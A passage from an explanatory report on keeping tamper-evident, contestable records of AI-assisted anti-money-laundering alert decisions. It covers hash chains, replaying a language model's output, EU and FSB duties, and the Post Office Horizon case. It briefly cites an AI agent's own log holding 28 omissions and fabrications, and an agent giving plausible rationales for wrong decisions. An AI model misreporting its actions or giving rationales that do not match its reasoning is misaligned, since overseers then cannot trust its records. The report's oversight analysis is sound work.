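| Analyst's first view | J. Pell, 2 April, 09:14: escalate. Entered before the model's output appeared |
| Analyst's action | J. Pell, 09:26: escalated. "Mother's Day does not explain 23 first-time payers or the transfer abroad. No invoices on file." |
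| Checker's action | M. Hartley, 11:40: approved. "Compared all 23 payers with the account history. None had paid the shop before." |

The case record refers to this standing record:

| Field | Standing record 3, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Close an alert that the model recommends closing |
| Control level | Machine advises |
| Permitted override | One-way: the analyst may escalate, with a second person's approval |
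| Justification | The bank treats a missed launderer as 20 times as costly as a needless investigation |
| Evidence | Model version 4.1 recommended closing 600 test alerts. Blind reviewers found that 18 needed escalating. Analysts caught 11 of those and needlessly escalated 30 others |
| Limits | Personal and small-business accounts at least six months old |
| Proposed by | Alert team leader, 5 January 2026 |
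| Approved by | Compliance officer, 12 January 2026 |
| Owner | Alert team leader |
| Review | 12 July 2026, or immediately if the model changes |

(A real standing record would name the people as well as their jobs.)

An auditor who compares the two will find that the bank tested version 4.1 of the model and that version 4.2 handled the florist's alert. The change should have triggered a review, but the standing record doesn't show one. J. Pell's decision was still sensible, but nobody knows whether version 4.2 makes the same number of mistakes as the version the compliance officer approved.

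The auditor can also dispute the justification, because somebody wrote it down. By the bank's figures, the 11 correct escalations are worth 220 needless investigations and the analysts caused only 30, so the override looks worthwhile. But reading 600 alerts at half an hour each takes 300 hours, or about 27 hours for each suspicious customer caught. If a correct escalation were really worth 5 needless investigations instead of 20, the bank might decide to spend those hours elsewhere.

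The approval rule makes escalating more work than accepting the model's recommendation, because an analyst who escalates has to wait for a colleague to agree. The bank should therefore send a random sample of closures to a checker too.

No analyst or checker reviews a transaction that never raises an alert, so there is no case record for it. The bank therefore needs to keep the payments themselves and a dated history of its rules and thresholds. An auditor can then run an old fixed rule on old payments with a lower threshold and list the customers it flags whom nobody reviewed. Similarly, when safety engineers authorise a bypass, the permit has to show exactly when the protection was off.

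### Making records hard to alter

A bank under investigation might be tempted to falsify its records. Append-only storage makes this harder by letting staff add entries but not change or delete them. To correct a mistake, an employee adds a new entry that refers to the old one, and both stay visible. An administrator with enough access may still get around the restriction, so the bank also needs a way to detect changes.

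The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns a record of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the record gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new record together. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, writes this as:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

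Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two, and *H* is the hash function.

A toy version shows the effect. Suppose each record is a number, and the fingerprint is the last two digits of 7 × (previous fingerprint) + (new record), starting from zero. Someone later changes the second record from 45 to 46:

| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
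|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 40 |

The third record is unchanged, but its fingerprint no longer matches, and most later fingerprints wouldn't either. The toy function is easy to cheat, since changing 45 to 145 would leave every fingerprint the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

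*aiAuthZ* (2026), another system for controlling AI agents, also numbers its entries. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. It distinguishes a missing number from a broken link or an altered record.

A hash chain is not enough if the bank keeps the only copy. An administrator who can rewrite the whole table can change the second record and recompute every fingerprint after it, leaving a chain that looks intact. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator store the latest fingerprint outside the system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also points out that an auditor still has to trust an organisation that runs its own log. The paper proposes storing fingerprints on a blockchain, but an outside auditor or a timestamping service could hold them too. Under *Mandato*'s preferred arrangement, a provider with official EU status would timestamp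 and seal the fingerprints, which gives them a legal presumption of integrity.

The outside copy protects only the records made before it was sent. If the bank sends out a fingerprint every midnight, someone who alters a record at noon on the day it was made can rebuild the chain before that night's fingerprint goes out. Sending a fingerprint every few minutes would leave much less time for this.

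### False and missing entries

A hash chain with an outside copy proves that nobody has changed an entry since that copy was made, but not that the entry was true. If M. Hartley never compared the 23 payers with the account history, the chain will still preserve a false statement that she did.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an AI agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Mandato* says an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only mean that no entry has disappeared from the chain, because an action that was never recorded leaves no gap.

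Evidence of wrongdoing is therefore easier to find in a bank's log than evidence of good conduct. If the record of permissions is complete, one authentic entry can prove that an analyst closed an alert without permission. The bank's own entries cannot prove that this never happened, however many there are, because the bank might have left out the entry that would show it.

The remedy is to compare records that different systems keep. Suppose the monitoring software counted 2,078 alerts in a month, but the case system holds only 2,075 case records. Three alerts have no case record, and someone has to account for them. Login records can also show whether M. Hartley opened the account history before 11:40. Such comparisons work only if the same person can't alter both systems.

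The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when people can't contest a computer's records. Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in its branches around 2000, was conventional accounting software, not learned AI. Subpostmasters, who ran many of those branches, began to see shortfalls they couldn't explain. They had been able to trace a shortfall to its cause in paper accounts, but couldn't with Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*.

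The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that from 2000 to the autumn of 2013 the Post Office relied on Horizon's data to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the inquiry's chairman concluded Post Office bosses had "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data "was always accurate".

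A hash chain would not have helped the subpostmasters, because it would have preserved the wrong balances. They needed records of the transactions behind each balance and of the software's known faults, and an investigator who didn't assume the computer was right. If a bank blames an analyst for missing a launderer, the analyst needs the same things. The people whose conduct a case record describes should therefore be able to read it and add their own account.

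### Replaying a language model's decision

An auditor can rerun a fixed rule on the same data and get the same answer, but this often fails with a language model. The model usually chooses each word partly at random, and even when the operator turns that off, small differences in how busy servers process requests can change the result. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) measured how such settings affected models on financial tasks and found that larger models tended to be less consistent. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model before the audit.

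That paper concludes that regulated firms should put reproducibility ahead of capability. This seems the wrong priority for most decisions about alerts. A weaker model that gives the same wrong answer every time is easy to replay, but it misses more launderers. The bank can get most of what an auditor needs by saving the model's full input and output at the time of each decision.

A test in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) supports this. The paper describes a system in which AI agents develop trading strategies, and it gave a language model acting as auditor three versions of the records from 44 runs:

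| What the auditor received | Requested evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without that organisation | 43.2% | 0 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 |

A human auditor might cope better with a disorganised folder, but keeping the files was not enough. The successful replays reran the system's checks using the saved proposal from its "Judge" stage, rather than asking an AI to make the judgement again. In the florist's case, an auditor would similarly take the stored recommendation as given and confirm that the bank's software handled it correctly, for example that it sent the case to an analyst with the right permissions.

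Rerunning the model can still be informative if the bank doesn't mistake it for a reconstruction. Suppose the bank runs the florist's file through the model 20 more times, and the model recommends closing the file 13 times. This shows that the recommendation was close to a coin toss, which would have been useful for the analyst to know, but it doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer on 1 April.

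### Why a written rationale is not proof

The model's output on the florist included a reason, Mother's Day, but that reason may not have caused the recommendation. A language model produces its explanation the same way as the rest of its text, and a plausible explanation need not describe the computation that led to the answer. In Sharma's fraud test, the agent's wrong reversals all came with coherent rationales.

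The FSB's June 2026 consultation report suggests logging a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer, to help explain outputs. But an annex warns that displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps the model actually used. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) points out this conflict in its *Response to Consultation* and recommends relying on execution records: what the system received and retrieved, which tools it used and what they returned, what permissions it had, and what people approved or overrode. A bank could also keep the model's reasoning, but label it as unverified.

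A bank can partly test a rationale by changing the fact that the rationale relies on. It could move the florist's payments from March to August and ask the model several more times. If the model recommends closing the alert as often as before, Mother's Day probably made little difference. If it recommends closing the alert much less often, the date mattered, though other facts may have too.

People also invent reasons afterwards, so J. Pell's note doesn't prove how she decided. But she entered her first view before she saw the model's answer, her note makes claims an auditor can check against the payments, and the auditor can ask her about it.

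### Legal duties to keep records

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. The article also doesn't require the log to identify the person who reviewed an output, except for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match.

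Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* summarises. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

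They will rarely apply to money-laundering detection, for the reasons given earlier. The Commission's guidelines say the same, according to *High risk AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry.

The more important duty for an alert comes from Article 77 of the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation. A bank must keep a record of each assessment of whether activity is suspicious, including the information it considered and the result, even if it files no report. American regulators, by contrast, have told banks they do not have to document a decision not to file.

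The article doesn't mention AI, and it isn't obvious what counts as an "assessment". An alert that software closes probably counts, because the software has checked the activity and produced a result. It is less clear whether a payment that never crossed a threshold has been assessed. A bank that keeps a record of its old rules and thresholds will be in a better position on either reading.

A bank must keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends, and authorities can require up to five more years in particular cases. If a bank assesses an alert in 2028 and the customer leaves in 2045, it must keep the record until at least 2050. Vendors are unlikely to keep a 2028 model running that long, so the bank probably won't be able to explain the decision by rerunning the model.

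The bank may keep a reference to some information instead of a copy, but only if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. This nearly requires tamper-resistant storage for those records, though the regulation lets the bank choose the method.

The FSB's Sound Practice 3 covers the standing record better than the case record. In the June version, it suggests that firms document each use of AI throughout its life. The documentation can include:

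- the model, the reason for choosing it, and its approved and prohibited uses
- data sources, assumptions and limitations
- who is accountable
- results from testing and monitoring
- for generative AI, versions of the prompts and settings, so that the firm can return to an earlier one

Some large banks keep all this in a central inventory that also tracks approvals. Some add the tools each AI agent can use and the limits within which the bank has certified it.

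### Oversight levels that nobody chose

Several respondents to the FSB's consultation thought its practices would leave a gap in the evidence. Devin says the inventory records the use of AI in general, but not why someone relied on a particular output. For example, a bank could describe its alert model perfectly and still be unable to explain why it cleared the florist.

ÆQUOM's *Response to Consultation*, from a compliance practitioner, adds that firms rarely choose their level of oversight. A process starts with full human review, the volume grows, and the review "quietly thins". Suppose five analysts each work seven and a half hours a day and have 22.5 minutes for each of 100 daily alerts. If the volume rises to 900 with the same staff, they have two and a half minutes for each. The recorded control level is still "machine advises", but the model is now deciding most of the cases.

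ÆQUOM recommends that firms record which level they chose, who chose it, why, and what would make them reconsider. The standing record above covers most of this, but its only triggers are a date and a change of model, so it would not have caught the fall in time spent reviewing each alert. The bank should add a condition such as "review if the average time per alert falls below ten minutes".

ÆQUOM also complains that firms say someone "reviewed" an output without naming the reviewer or the criteria. Shankar S, in *Response to Consultation*, objects more broadly that the FSB's practices describe governance inputs, such as frameworks, risk assessments and monitoring. A firm could adopt all twelve practices and still be unable to show that any of them operated when it made a specific decision.

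Shankar S also asks what brings a person into the decision. In several of the FSB's examples, people step in when the AI reports low confidence or detects that a customer is frustrated. If low confidence is the trigger, nobody will step in when the model is confident but wrong. He proposes checking whether the trigger, the information the overseer receives and the power to intervene are each independent of the system. The florist's case does well on the first two, because a separate fixed rule raised the alert and the analyst saw the payments before the model's assessment.

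These respondents have a stake in the subject. Shankar S draws on his own framework, and AIUC cites its own standard in its example. They offer arguments and professional experience, not measurements of how often oversight drifts or records fail. But the Sydney hospital study found a very similar problem. Nurses almost always completed the required double-checks but rarely did them independently.

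If the nurses had recorded what each of them knew before checking, the hospital could have noticed sooner that their checks weren't independent, but the records wouldn't have made them independent. Even with better records, a bank still has to plant test cases or arrange blind reviews to find out whether its reviewers can find errors.

### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The main burden of a case record is the time people spend writing it. If a proper reason takes two extra minutes for each of 50,000 alerts a year, that adds up to about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. Software can fill in the times, versions and permissions automatically. Requiring a full written reason only when an analyst disagrees with the model would again make agreeing easier. Requiring a short reason for every alert and a longer one for account closures seems a better use of the same hours.

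Devin argues that firms already bear much of the cost, because they keep most of these records and mainly need to link them to the decision. He expects this to be cheaper than reconstructing a decision during an investigation, though he gives no figures. The industry worries more about suppliers. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, told the FSB that major AI providers often use proprietary audit logging, so a firm that uses several must build separate arrangements that it can't easily move. A bank can reduce this problem with contracts that require each vendor to export logs in a usable format.

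Append-only storage conflicts with privacy requirements. EU banks must delete personal data when the retention period ends, unless another law requires them to keep it longer, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain contains fingerprints of the content, and the encrypted content is stored separately. When the period ends, the software erases the content and leaves the fingerprints, so the chain can still be verified.

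A fingerprint kept after the content is erased can still reveal that content if it is easy to guess. If a field can only be "reported" or "not reported", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the content before computing the fingerprint prevents this, provided the bank erases the number along with the content. The log also records in detail how each analyst works, so the bank should limit who can read it and what managers may use it for.

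Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a contestable record. Article 73 of the EU regulation bars a bank from telling the customer or any third party that it has filed a suspicious activity report, or even that it is assessing the customer's transactions. The ban therefore covers the florist's alert from the start, and any outside company that holds the bank's fingerprints should receive no case content.

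*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) warns that larger records can reveal what kind of data they contain. If only reported customers have long files, someone who sees just the file sizes could guess which customers were reported. The paper proposes making every piece of audit evidence the same size.

The subpostmasters needed to see the records against them, but a bank can't show a suspected launderer everything. It can keep the explanation of an account decision separate from the suspicion file. The florist can then see the payments the bank relied on and dispute the closure, without learning whether the bank reported her. The secrecy rule allows the bank to show supervisors the file, so they can compare it with the explanation she received and check that the explanation was honest.
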